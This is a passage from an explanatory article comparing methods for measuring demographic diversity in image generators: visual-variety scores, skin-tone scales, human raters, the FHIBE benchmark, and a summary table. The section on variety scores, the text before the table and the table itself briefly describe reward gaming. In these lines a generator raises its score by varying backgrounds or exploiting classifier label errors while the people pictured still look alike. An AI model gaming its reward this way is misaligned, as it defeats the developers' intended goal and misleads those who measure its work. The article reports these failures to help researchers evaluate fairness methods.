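To calculate it, a program fills a table with the similarity between every pair of pictures and divides each entry by the number of pictures. The λ_i are the table's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the pictures group together. The score is the effective number of different pictures. If a set has 12 copies of one picture and four copies of a completely different one, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. With eight copies of each, the score is 2.

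The score needs no list of races or genders, but it doesn't separate differences in race or gender from other visual differences. Sixteen images of white men in completely different settings could score close to 16, while images of eight women and eight men in front of the same grey wall might score much lower. A generator trained on this score could raise its reward by varying the background. Cropping the images to the faces would help, but differences in glasses, expression and lighting would still count.

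Onoda and colleagues distinguish such general diversity from their own aim of covering chosen categories. They also mention RAIGen, which looks for rare attributes inside the generator without a predefined list. RAIGen could reveal a missing group that the developer had not considered, but someone would still have to decide which rare attributes should appear more often.

#### Skin-tone scales

Skin tone is more directly visible than race. Dermatologists developed the six-point Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and the sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-point scale that covers darker skin in more detail. Researchers often merge the points into a few groups; Esposito and colleagues used three, and OpenAI used four.

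People don't always agree on where a face belongs on such a scale. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Candice Schumann and colleagues at Google found that annotators could usually come close to an expert's rating on the Monk scale, even in difficult lighting, but that their ratings varied systematically between world regions. The researchers recommend using annotators from different places and collecting more ratings for each picture.

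A skin-tone scale also doesn't distinguish groups that differ in other ways. In OpenAI's comparison, the entropy for skin tone rose from 0.18 with DALL·E 3 to 0.50 with GPT-4o, while the share of East and Southeast Asian people fell from 7% to 2%. A developer who checked only skin tone would have seen a large improvement and missed this decline.

#### Asking people

Human raters can judge a whole set of pictures without sorting each face into a category. OpenAI, for example, asked whether DALL·E 2's pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This question is closer to what users care about than a classifier's count, but a single answer doesn't show who is missing. Raters may also notice a few unusual pictures and overlook that the people in the rest look alike.

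Raters' answers also depend on where they live, and recruiting them in several countries costs too much to repeat for thousands of prompts whenever the generator changes.

#### Self-reported labels

In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a collection of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented to the use of their pictures and reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. Older face datasets often lack both consent and self-reported labels.

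Before trusting a classifier's counts, a developer can use FHIBE to check whether the classifier makes more mistakes on some groups of real people than on others, though FHIBE can't supply labels for generated people. A mismatch between the classifier's label and a person's self-reported one isn't necessarily a mistake, because perceived and self-reported categories can differ.

### How the methods compare

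The table includes classifier-based training for comparison. Its fourth column shows whether training directly rewards the generator for matching the categories. Such a reward can teach the generator to exploit mistakes in the labels.

| Method | Where categories enter | Who or what assigns them | Does training reward a match? | Main cost | Known or likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on classifier scores | Reward and usually evaluation | A classifier | Yes | A long training run | Exploited cues, typical-looking faces, missing groups |
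| Prompt rewriting | Added words | A language model or a developer's list | No | A language model call for each request | Changed meaning, historical errors, stereotypes from the generator |
| Fair Diffusion | Table of extra descriptions | The user or developer | No | Extra network calculations at every step | Concepts missing from the table |
| FairImagen and Weak Guidance | Groups chosen for correction | The developer | No | Extra processing during generation | Poorer match with the prompt |
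| Reweighting filtered data | None needed | No one | No | Training a classifier to detect the filter's effect | Keeps the skew of the full collection |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic pictures | Prompts for the training pictures, sometimes their labels | The developer, sometimes a classifier | No, but the pictures carry the categories | Making tens of thousands of pictures, then training | Inherited stereotypes, overshooting the target |
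| Stable Bias | Prompts for the comparison portraits | The researchers | No, used for measurement | Many extra pictures | Clusters that mix groups or reflect clothing |
| General visual variety | None needed | No one | No, it rewards any difference | Comparing all the pictures in a set | Varied backgrounds with similar people |
| Skin-tone scales | Points on the scale | Annotators or a model | Only if used as a reward | Several ratings for each picture | Lighting, regional disagreement, groups with similar skin tones |
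| Human raters | The question or the rater's own judgment | The raters | No, used for measurement | Payment and time | Small samples, different expectations |
| FHIBE | Participants' answers | The people pictured | No, used to test classifiers | Recruiting and paying participants | No labels for generated people |
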